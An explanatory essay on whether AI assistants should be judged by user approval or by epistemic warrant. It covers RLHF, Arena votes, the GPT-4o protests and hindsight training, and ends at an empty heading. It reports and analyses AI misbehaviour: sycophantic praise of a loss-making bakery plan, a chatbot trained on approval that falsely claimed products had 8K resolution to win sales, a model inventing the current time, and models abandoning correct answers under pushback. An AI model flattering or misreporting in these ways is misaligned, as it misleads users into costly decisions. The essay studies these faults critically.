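# Judging AI responses by user approval or by epistemic warrant

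## What approval, engagement, benefit and warrant each measure

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need to tell good responses from bad ones, partly to compare the language models behind the assistants and partly because they train new models on these judgments. Some methods measure *user approval*, which is whether the person who got the response liked it. Others assess *epistemic warrant*, which is whether evidence or sound reasoning supports the response's claims. Responses that users approve of are often well supported too, since people generally prefer correct answers. When approval and warrant conflict, developers have to decide whether an assistant should give people what they approve of, what benefits them, or what the evidence supports.

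### How people judge a response

The simplest way to measure approval is a rating, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that ChatGPT collects. Researchers often ask for more detail. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), a study of AI-written overviews in search results, users score an overview from one to five and then tick reasons for their score. The reasons offered are positive for a score of four or five and complaints for anything lower. The researchers also try to predict the score from behaviour alone. One user searched for "Conference poster layout", looked at the overview for 42.6 seconds, then searched again for a two-column poster and a colour scheme. The prediction system treated the long look as a sign that the overview was too wordy, and the user had indeed ticked "Too Verbose", but reading for that long could also have meant interest.

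A pairwise choice avoids the rating scale. On Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the votes feed public leaderboards, and the site shares some of the feedback with developers, who also test unreleased models there.

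Companies also track what people do over weeks. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives less weight to time spent and clicks than to whether users leave "having done what you came for". OpenAI also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to what is useful. Time spent and return visits can move in opposite directions, since a user who gets a quick, complete answer has a short session and may well return tomorrow. But a count of visits doesn't distinguish that user from one who returns because the conversation is pleasant.

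Some questions have reference answers that responses can be marked against. TruthfulQA, a widely used test, has 817 such questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Marking is quick and doesn't depend on anyone's mood. But it covers only the answer, not the reasoning behind it, so a correct guess earns full marks. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite work suggesting that tests of this kind encourage models to guess when they should admit uncertainty.

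Where no answer key exists, developers turn to experts. For *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional tasks, people who work in the relevant industry compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Some models were still recognisable by their style, and one occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts also judged more than substance, and the model that did best in that round excelled particularly on appearance, such as document formatting. Their judgments are better informed than a layperson's but are still preferences. Experts can also write down in advance what a good response must contain. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians to build such lists of criteria, called rubrics, for long and complex conversations.

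### What the words mean

User approval is a user's favourable reaction to a response. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, scores and votes all measure it. Engagement is how much and how often people use a system. Someone can approve of an answer and never use the system again, or use an assistant they find irritating every day because it is the only one their employer pays for.

*Functional benefit* is how a response helps its user, such as by giving comfort, motivation or a better outcome, whether or not its claims are supported. It is harder to measure than approval because much of it comes after the user has rated the response. For example, a user may thank an assistant for advice that looks terrible a few days later. *Considered benefit* is the benefit as the user would judge it later, knowing the consequences.

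*Truth* doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never looks at. It may be true that the coin landed heads even though nobody can ever tell.

Warrant is the support that evidence, sound reasoning or a reliable process gives to a claim. The encyclopedia entry uses the closely related term "justification". Warrant doesn't guarantee truth, and a belief can be true without it. In one of the entry's examples, William is confident for no particular reason that a coin will land tails, and it does. His belief was true, but nothing supported it. Another example, from Plato, is closer to the situation of someone reading fluent text from a machine. A lawyer uses clever but bad arguments to persuade a jury of something that happens to be true, so the jurors hold a true belief without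 good grounds for it.

Good grounds can also lead to a false belief. Many people expected Hillary Clinton to win the 2016 US presidential election, and those who had weighed the evidence carefully had support for that forecast, though it was wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such support comes from the evidence a person has or from the process that produced the belief, but both views allow a well-supported belief to be false. On the process view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains it, a process must produce true beliefs well over half the time, but it need not do so every time. Wishful thinking and guesswork fail that standard, even when they happen to produce a true belief.

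Warrant also comes in degrees, unlike truth. Three independent surveys support a claim better than one does. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, extend the idea from a person's beliefs to a model's advice, and they distinguish warrant from confidence, trust and correctness. A model may express high confidence in a recommendation and then reverse it when the user rewords the question. In that case, the user could learn little from the model's confidence about how well the recommendation was supported.

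Finally, *reliability* is a property of a system rather than of a single answer. It is how often the system is right across the cases people use it for, including when the user pushes back. An assistant that gives the right figure but drops it as soon as someone objects is less reliable than its first answers suggest.

### Four replies to a bakery plan

Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan for a bakery and asks whether it will work. Total costs are $9,000 a month. The user expects to sell 1,500 loaves a month at $5 each, which would bring in $7,500. On these figures, the bakery would lose $1,500 a month.

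The assistant replies that the plan is excellent and will make money, and that the user has a real talent for business. The user is delighted, signs a lease and starts losing $1,500 a month.

In the correction, the assistant replies that the plan loses $1,500 a month and would break even at 1,800 loaves or at $6 a loaf. The user is disappointed and holds off signing.

In the lucky praise case, the assistant gives the same reply as in the first case, word for word. Then the landlord, for reasons nobody could have foreseen, cuts the rent by $2,000. Costs fall to $7,000 and the bakery makes a profit of $500 a month.

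*The useless truth.* The assistant accurately explains how accountants spread the cost of an oven over its working life, and cites good sources. The user did not ask about this, and it is irrelevant to whether they should open the shop.

| Reply | Pleases the user at the time? | Benefits the user? | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The praise | Yes | A happy evening, then a monthly loss | No |
| The correction | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
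| The lucky praise | Yes | Yes, because the rent fell | No |
| The useless truth | No | No | Yes |

The praise and the lucky praise are the same text, written on the same evidence, so they are equally unwarranted. The two cases differ only in the landlord. Measuring benefit later therefore still doesn't measure warrant, and a user surveyed after a year might well rate the lucky praise as excellent advice. Baron and Hershey found in 1988 that people judge the same decision to be better when it ends well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* revisits that finding in a replication.

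The falling rent also complicates the case for the correction. If the assistant had gone on to predict that the bakery would lose money, its forecast would have been well supported but wrong, and a user who stayed out of the business because of it would have missed out on $500 a month. Warranted advice usually benefits the user, but it isn't guaranteed to in any individual case. The useless truth shows that a reply can also be warranted and help nobody.

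### From preferences to a trained assistant

Developers use approval both to see how their product is doing and to train it, so a rating given for the praise can affect the model as well as mislead the developers. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Developers start with a model that can only continue text. Lambert gives such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It adds George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators and fragments that look like website data. So developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it replies to a question instead of continuing the text.

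Next, the developers collect human preferences by having people read different answers to the same request and mark which is better. They use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model, to give each answer a single number. The number is higher for the sort of answer that people tended to prefer.

In the last step, the assistant writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the assistant more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. No human needs to read these answers, because the reward model stands in for the people whose choices it learned from.

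In the bakery example, a rater compares the praise with the correction and picks the praise. The data records that choice, but not whether the rater multiplied 1,500 by 5 or simply liked the tone. A rater who did the sum would probably pick the correction, and the same training process would then push the assistant the other way. Whether the three steps favour pleasing answers therefore depends on what the raters notice and reward. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", meaning a measurable stand-in for what the developers really want. Mathematical results and well-documented failures both show what can happen when training pushes hard on a stand-in.

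RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the result, such as many mathematics problems, and the reward then depends on that check rather than on whether anyone likes the answer. This works for the bakery's arithmetic but helps much less with whether this user, given their savings and temperament, should open a bakery.

### Sycophancy and hallucination

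The praise is an example of *sycophancy*, which means shifting a response towards what the user wants to hear at the expense of what is warranted. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophancy, and neither is sympathy that the situation calls for. Most researchers use the term for a pattern in a model's output, without implying that the model wants something, as a human sycophant does.

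Researchers agree on little beyond that. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. The same experts disagreed widely when they rated 24 specific behaviours. Their agreement was 0.18 on a measure where 1 would mean that individual raters agreed perfectly. The behaviour they rated most sycophantic on average was changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects. Ye and colleagues also distinguish deference to a user's position ("the plan will make money") from deference to the user as a person ("you have a real head for business"). The bakery praise does both, and a test for one can miss the other.

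*Hallucination* is false output that no cue from the user prompted. For example, an assistant might invent a price when the user asks, in a neutral tone, what flour costs wholesale. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) attributes such inventions to chatbots producing text that is likely, given the text they learned from, without grounding it in reliable evidence. One way to tell hallucination from sycophancy is to change the cue, such as by presenting the same bakery plan as the work of a stranger whom the user distrusts. If the praise disappears, it was sycophancy, but the new cue gives the assistant no reason to change an invented flour price. The two faults can also occur together, as when an assistant makes up a market report to support its praise.

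*Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that sycophancy and hallucination differ less than they seem to. In its mathematical model, the two faults have the same structure because in each a system fails to distinguish its real goal from something easier to observe. The user's agreement stands in for honesty in sycophancy, and fluency or confidence stands in for accuracy in hallucination. This claim is about how the faults arise. They still differ in practice, since removing the user's cue helps with sycophancy but not with hallucination.

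Approval can also reward hallucination, even when users aren't seeking flattery. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people evaluate verified correct answers and plausible but deliberately false ones. Most participants also saw refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question." Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, but they were more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. The researchers chose the questions, so participants had no personal stake in the answers, and people might be less forgiving of a false answer about their own money. Still, a developer who trained an assistant on those satisfaction scores alone would teach it to make up an answer rather than admit that it didn't know.

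Developers have to weigh these measures against one another, because training needs a single score for each answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the signals that go into that score, including whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and whether users like them, and adds that the weight given to each shapes how the finished model behaves. In the bakery example, the praise does well on liking and badly on correctness, and the correction does the reverse, so the weights determine which response the model learns to give the next person with a similar plan.

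## The case for judging responses by what they do for the user

Some developers, researchers and users judge an assistant by what it does for the person using it, even if evidence doesn't support everything it says. They disagree about how to assess this. Some would ask users and take their approval as the standard. Others prefer to go by whether users think they benefited after reflecting on it, because people often regret things they liked at the time. Neither group has to agree with the pragmatist philosophers who think usefulness can justify a belief.

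### The user as judge

Much of the case for judging responses by user approval rests on autonomy. Adults decide for themselves what to read, whom to confide in and whether to start a business, without first having to prove that they have good grounds. On this view, a company that sells them an assistant has no more right than a bookshop to overrule their choices.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives the company's version of the argument in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025). He wants people to be able to use its tools "in the way that they want, within very broad bounds of safety". For example, he says ChatGPT shouldn't flirt much by default but should if an adult asks. He also says it shouldn't give suicide instructions by default, but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. He limits this freedom where it would cause harm or restrict someone else's freedom,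 and he puts safety first for teenagers.

Users also know things about themselves that an assistant doesn't. Someone who asks about a bakery plan knows how much they have saved, how well they cope with risk, and whether they want a thorough critique or some encouragement the night before opening. A reply that suits one person may annoy another. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post about an overly flattering update that the company withdrew in April 2025, says that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

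Many requests have no correct answer to check a response against. A wedding speech's success, for example, mostly consists in the speaker and the guests liking it. Arena's operators, writing when the site was called LMArena, described human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and concluded that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress.

Finally, overruling users means relying on someone else's judgment, and developers have interests of their own. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that people have no reason to trust AI companies to choose a model for them, since the companies will push them towards the cheapest one. A company could also say that a change is for users' good when it mainly saves money. Supporters of the approval standard needn't aim to maximise engagement, though. Gizmodo quotes Altman in October 2025 promising a ChatGPT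 that acts like a friend "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing".

### Votes as a measure of quality

Arena's leaderboard ranks models by user approval. Visitors enter their own requests, so no developer decides in advance what a good answer contains. They then choose the answer they prefer from two, call a tie, or mark both as bad. The models are anonymous, so voters can't favour a famous name. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, and the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other.

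*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, analysed more than 240,000 votes and found that the public's choices agreed well with those of expert raters. According to The Next Web (2026), developers consult the rankings before releasing models, although the votes record which answer people prefer, not whether it is correct.

A leaderboard is an imperfect fit for the autonomy argument. If 60% of voters like warm replies and 40% like terse ones, the warm model wins, and a developer who trains for the leaderboard will give warm replies to everyone, including the other 40%. Respect for individual choice would favour offering both. The public's standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes to study rising standards. It can do this because many of the models are fixed versions that voters judge over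 many months, so if one does worse than it used to, the voters or its competitors must have changed. People also vote soon after reading, before bad advice about a lease, for example, has had time to cause problems.

### The protests over GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with the more advanced GPT-5. Most users immediately lost access to the older model, and many of those who protested said they missed its warmth. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, which Platformer quotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human".

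*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one person wrote. Others objected to having no say, and one compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest.

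For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts over eight months and used a language model to sort them. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 31% cited its style or the quality of its responses. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, and Altman called the sudden removal a mistake. When OpenAI retired the model for good in February 2026, it said that feedback about GPT-4o's style and warmth had shaped later models, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is (OpenAI, 2026). Here, users told the company about a quality it had underrated.

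It is harder to say how many users felt this way. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts and those Wu studied from 6,270, and all of them used the protest's hashtag. OpenAI reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure may understate the model's appeal, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had kept it available only to paying users.

The attachment is also open to challenge as evidence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reads the protest as grief over a lost attachment, and cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its withdrawal. If that happened here, users' loyalty is partly a result of the training and can't independently show that the training was good. But people also grow attached to good doctors and teachers, so attachment alone doesn't show manipulation. The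 protests support letting people choose their model more strongly than they support the claim that GPT-4o gave better responses.

### A user who is pleased and misled

The praise for the bakery plan is a hard case for the approval standard. The user is delighted, so the reply counts as a success until they notice the losses. A defender of the standard might say that the user's opinion will change once the bills arrive, but that makes the later opinion the standard. The defender could instead say that the user wouldn't have approved if they had known the plan loses $1,500 a month. Then only informed approval counts, and a user's approval can't settle whether the user is informed.

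The autonomy argument doesn't justify the praise either. People run their own lives by acting on what they believe, and this user chose to open a profitable bakery. The assistant's false statement stopped them from getting what they chose, much as removing a model from the menu stops users from getting the one they chose.

User approval is a more persuasive standard when people know what they are getting. Caddy (2026), in *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, writes about people who love the constant praise that she finds annoying, and the user quoted in her headline recognises the sycophancy. Anyone who wants to take this pleasure away owes that user a reason. But a user can know that an assistant flatters people without knowing which of its statements are false. They might discount "you have a real talent for business" and still believe the assistant's profit forecast.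 Approval is therefore a good standard for tone, style and fiction, but a poor one for claims that users will act on and can't check. Finding out how often people's ratings follow accuracy takes experiments.

Altman goes beyond approval, since on his view what people really want can differ from what they approve of now. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes an August 2025 post in which he wrote that treating adults like adults will sometimes mean "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* quotes his worry about people who feel better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudges them away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it".

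### Why people do things they don't endorse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can happen even if nobody deceives the user. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, thinking the guest loves chips, while the guest hopes the host will move the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host can't tell from the amount eaten whether the guest wants more.

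Their mathematical model applies the idea to a feed of posts or videos, treating a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side moves the user straight on to the next one with probability *p*, and the reflective side stays interested with probability *q*. Each item is worth *v* on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards. Each item also uses time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

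A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the user looks at 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The reflective side has then had enough, but impulse keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

- Expected items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

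The reflective side decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. For example, suppose *v* is 1.4 and *W* is 1.

| Content | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull (*p* = 0, *q* = 4/5) | 5 | 2 |
| Some pull (*p* = 1/2, *q* = 4/5) | 6 | 1 |
| Strong pull (*p* = 2/3, *q* = 4/5) | 7 | 0 |
| No pull, longer-lasting interest (*p* = 0, *q* = 6/7) | 7 | 2.8 |

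Someone who looks at seven items may be getting a lot from the platform or nothing, and you can't tell which from session length. If the pull is any stronger than in the third row, the user quits altogether, so a company that kept strengthening it would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero net benefit. They also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to put down. With such content, some extra pull can help the user, but maximising engagement still makes the pull stronger than is best for the user.

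The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that people's behavior reflects what they want. Removing the profit motive therefore wouldn't solve the problem. The model is about engagement, and ratings may be a better guide to what users want, since asking people for an opinion gives them a chance to reflect. But people can also tap a thumbs-up on impulse, especially after a compliment.

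### A mode for long-term well-being

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI assistant provider offer at least one widely available mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being instead of approval of the next reply. Users would choose whether to turn it on. Approval would remain the standard for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can usually tell at once whether a response worked. The new mode is for relationships, personal goals and hard decisions.

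One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply and may well be true. But after weeks of similar replies, the user may have put off looking honestly at the situation, even though a rater would have approved of each reply.

Training against this is difficult because the harm comes late and no single reply causes it. Anderson and colleagues suggest several training signals. The easiest is to score each reply for things that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or see another person's side. Researchers would first need to check that those scores predict how people's lives go. Developers could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding approach compares whole conversations by their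 results, for example by preferring those that led to less regret. People would have to report back over time, and some studies could use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

Users would also pick the assistant's role, so that it isn't paternalistic. For the bakery plan, a "concierge" might format the spreadsheet, a "collaborator" might work through the figures with the user, and a "coach" might challenge the decision to sign a lease. The coach would have to explain its objection briefly, in terms of the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. OpenAI has taken a more uniform approach to some personal questions. In August 2025 it said ChatGPT shouldn't answer "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through. Someone who wants a direct opinion might find that paternalistic.

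The paper considers several objections. Follow-up surveys could invade people's privacy, so they should be voluntary and collect little data. Some people would leave the training alone and change only the product around the model, but the paper argues that a model trained for approval would keep undermining such changes. It also concedes that defaults and labels steer people even when they have a choice, and recommends auditing them.

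Another weakness of an optional mode is that the people who most enjoy flattery have the least reason to switch it off. Since this is a position paper, it also reports no trial showing that such a mode would benefit its users.

### Asking after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did test a way of training on later judgments. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a likely outcome before asking for their opinion. The main experiment used an imaginary shop and worked as follows:

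1. A simulated customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering whether the product has 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator, also a language model, compares two such conversations in light of their outcomes and picks the better one.
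5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to respond as it did in the preferred conversations.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that guess more favorable by lying. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two of three products had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the truth. The simulation may contain mistakes, but its designers can keep the chatbot's sales talk out of it, so a lie doesn't make the simulated product any better.

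The researchers measured how well customers really did. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, but less if a cheaper one would have been enough. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. Both rose when the training used feedback given with hindsight.

They then had 200 people use one of the two chatbots and rate it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

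| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well customers really did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A survey at the end of the conversation would have found almost no difference between the chatbots, but one of them left people worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

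The effects also extended beyond shopping. On a separate hallucination test, where higher scores are better, the underlying model scored 0.44 before either kind of training. Immediate feedback lowered that to 0.43 and hindsight raised it to 0.50. But Liang and colleagues used small models that are now old, and the participants weren't spending their own money on products they would have to use. People who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating, so they wouldn't have marked a chatbot down for talking them out of a suitable product.

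### Who makes the later judgment, and what they need to know

Most personal decisions have nothing like the shop's table, which settled whether a product met the customer's requirement. Someone who closes a bakery after two years might call it an expensive mistake or the best two years of their life, and their score on a life satisfaction questionnaire may not match either verdict. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual ones, but a cautious person can look back and wish they had been more impulsive.

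Letting users make the later judgment themselves respects their autonomy, but the advice may have changed the person who is judging it. Suppose someone leaves their partner because an assistant recommended it, builds a new life and is glad they left. If they had stayed, they might have been equally glad, in which case their approval would support whichever advice they had followed.

Luck can mislead them too, as in the lucky praise case. Simulated hindsight handles that case better than real hindsight, since a good simulation of the bakery would rarely include the landlord's rent cut. But the result then depends on how well evidence supports the simulation's forecasts, which is a question of warrant.

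Considered benefit also relies on warrant in another way, because the later judgment has to be informed. If the same flattering assistant also kept the bakery's accounts and falsely reported a profit every month, the user would keep endorsing its original advice while losing money. To count as informed, they need an accurate account of what happened and good reason to think that the advice contributed to it. Anderson and colleagues build some of this into their proposal by listing more accurate beliefs among the long-term outcomes that an assistant should promote and by defining sycophancy as unjustified agreement.

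Supporters of considered benefit can accept all this and still deny that every response needs warrant. Suppose an assistant tells a nervous runner, without evidence, that she will definitely finish her first marathon. She relaxes, runs and finishes. A year later she learns that the assurance was groundless and is still glad she heard it. She is now well informed, and she still approves of the assistant having made an unwarranted claim.

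## The case for putting warrant first

The runner was glad when the assistant told her she would definitely finish her marathon, but the assurance relaxed her because she thought the assistant had some basis for it. If she had known that it told every nervous runner the same thing, including those with injured knees, the assurance would probably have helped her much less. Those who put warrant first think an assistant should state things only as firmly as the evidence allows, and should look for ways to please or comfort people within that limit.

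### What a speaker owes a listener

One argument for warrant is that assertion, the philosophical term for stating something as true, invites people to stop checking and rely on the speaker. If you tell a stranger at a station that the last train leaves at 11:40, but you made the time up and they miss the train, they have a complaint against you even if your answer cheered them up. They would have much less of a complaint if you had said "I think it's around 11:40, but check the board."

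Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker needs knowledge or only good reasons to assert something, but both standards concern the speaker's grounds, not the listener's reaction. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, makes this point using J.L. Austin's distinction between the words themselves, the act of asserting them, and their effect on the listener. Suppose a model with no access to a calendar tells a user, "The meeting is at 3 PM," and the user plans to arrive at three. The user's approval is part of the effect, while warrant concerns the assertion. On this view, a good effect can't make up for missing grounds.

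### Whether a system without beliefs can assert anything

It is unclear whether this argument applies to machines. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's sentences have no literal meaning, which would imply that it asserts nothing. In their example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat in a window for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone listening can see what it is and takes her to mean the cricket bat, but most people would still judge that she said something false. Her intention therefore helps determine what her words mean, even when another reading is more natural. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all language depends on intentions in this way and that language models don't have the right kind.

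Other philosophers think chatbots' words do have meaning. But much of the argument from assertion holds even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, because they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output. People can also gain false beliefs from it. The user who reads that the bakery plan "will make money" takes the sentence in its ordinary English sense and signs a lease because of it. The figures don't support the sentence in that sense, whatever happens inside the model.

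DeVilling judges outputs by whether they function as claims that people treat as reliable, without attributing beliefs to the model. A station's departure board also has no beliefs or intentions, but it would be a bad board if it showed the platforms passengers hoped for instead of the correct ones.

Even among humans, listeners can sometimes rely on a statement that the speaker doesn't believe. In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Her pupils can properly rely on what she tells them.

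Even if a model can't invite anyone to rely on it, the company that offers it as a source of answers can. Companies weaken that invitation by warning users that their assistants make mistakes. But a general warning applies equally to every sentence the assistant writes, so users can't learn from it that they should trust the assistant's arithmetic and doubt its profit forecast.

### Bullshit and the polite liar

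In *On Bullshit* (2005), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes what goes wrong when people speak without caring about their grounds. He calls this bullshit and distinguishes it from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter cares only about the impression a statement makes, not whether it is true. One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July speaker who talks grandly about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The speaker wants the audience to think of him as a patriot and isn't trying to deceive them about American history.

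Bullshit can therefore be true. The lucky praise for the bakery plan is an example. The forecast came true because of the rent cut, but nobody had checked it against the figures. Frankfurt considers bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying because the bullshitter ignores the truth altogether.

Frankfurt defines bullshit by the speaker's attitude, and a model may not have one. DeVilling replaces the attitude with the reward used in training. On this version, a statement is bullshit if how confidently it is made depends on the impression it makes and not on the evidence. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces such statements because raters reward fluent, complete answers and mark down hedging and refusals. DeVilling calls the resulting model a "polite liar" but doesn't think it intends to deceive anyone. In October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered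 3:47 PM. When the user asked whether it was sure, it apologised and admitted that it had no access to the current time.

DeVilling also argues that calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, isn't enough. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 70% in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated. But if it words every answer as "The answer is X", the user hears 50 certainties, 15 of them false. DeVilling therefore proposes comparing the confidence of the wording with the strength of the evidence:

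Φ = expressed confidence / evidential support

A value near 1 means the two match. A much higher value means the model is overclaiming, and a much lower one means it is hedging despite good evidence. DeVilling presents Φ as an ideal, since nobody has a good general measure of evidential support. Measuring an answer's overlap with published sources, for example, only works if the sources are good.

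### Whether truth "carries no gradient"

DeVilling says that truth "carries no gradient" in RLHF. If so, making an answer more accurate would never raise its reward, so training would never push the model towards accuracy.

Raters do notice some errors. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, for example, people were most satisfied with correct answers. Suppose a rater compares a true answer with an equally pleasant false one, notices the error with probability *d*, and otherwise picks at random. The rater will then pick the true answer with probability (1 + *d*)/2. If raters notice only one error in ten, they will pick the true answer 55% of the time, and a reward model trained on enough of these choices will score true answers slightly higher.

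User approval is more likely to favor a false answer when that answer is also the more pleasant one. Suppose raters pick the correction of the bakery plan if they notice that the praise is wrong, which happens with probability *d*, and otherwise pick the praise. A standard reward model then learns to score the correction above the praise by ln(*d*/(1 − *d*)).

| Raters who notice the error | Correction's score minus the praise's score |
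|---|---|
| 80% | +1.39 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | −1.39 |

Training on user approval could teach a model to correct mistakes in arithmetic, which raters can check, but to flatter users about the local demand for sourdough, which raters can't. Users would also struggle to spot errors about sourdough demand. Such training can therefore reward accuracy on some topics, but it may do so least where users most need protection from errors.

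DeVilling's paper is conceptual and has no original data on how raters choose. It cites a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over physicians' answers, for both quality and empathy. Nobody assessed accuracy separately, so the study can't show whether evaluators preferred the chatbot's answers for their style or because they were better. Other researchers have since built a "bullshit index" to measure a model's indifference to truth directly.

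### Sycophancy as a vice

The arguments so far are about statements, but Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits focus on the character of an adviser who habitually makes such statements. In *Programmed to Please* (2026), they argue that sycophancy is a vice in Aristotle's sense. Aristotle describes two kinds of people who please too much. Obsequious people praise everything and never object, because they can't bear to cause displeasure. Flatterers do the same for personal gain. He places a virtue that resembles friendship between obsequiousness and quarrelsomeness. People who have it are pleasant company, but will cause some displeasure when going along with someone would do harm.

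AI sycophancy can take the form of either obsequiousness or flattery, according to Turner's summary of the argument for Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*. An assistant that drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects behaves like an obsequious person. The comparison with flatterers is less exact because the model gains nothing from complimenting the user, although the company gains if the user keeps subscribing.

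Turner and Eisikovits argue that AI sycophancy is a vice that harms people morally and epistemically. They point to chatbots that have fed users' delusions, and they worry that sycophancy could also harm liberal-democratic institutions. They also argue that it rules out true friendship with an AI, because in Aristotle's best kind of friendship each person wants what is good for the other, which sometimes means telling them that they are wrong. Turner thinks the problem is unusually hard to solve because people are biased towards validation and so reward the behaviour that harms them.

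Aristotle's vices are traits that people develop through their own choices, but a model gets its habits from training. It may be more accurate to say that a sycophantic model gives the advice a person with this vice would give, and that the people who trained it are responsible. That is enough to explain what is wrong with the lucky praise, even though the user made money, because an adviser who would have praised any plan can't help someone find out whether theirs is good.

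### Standards of truthfulness

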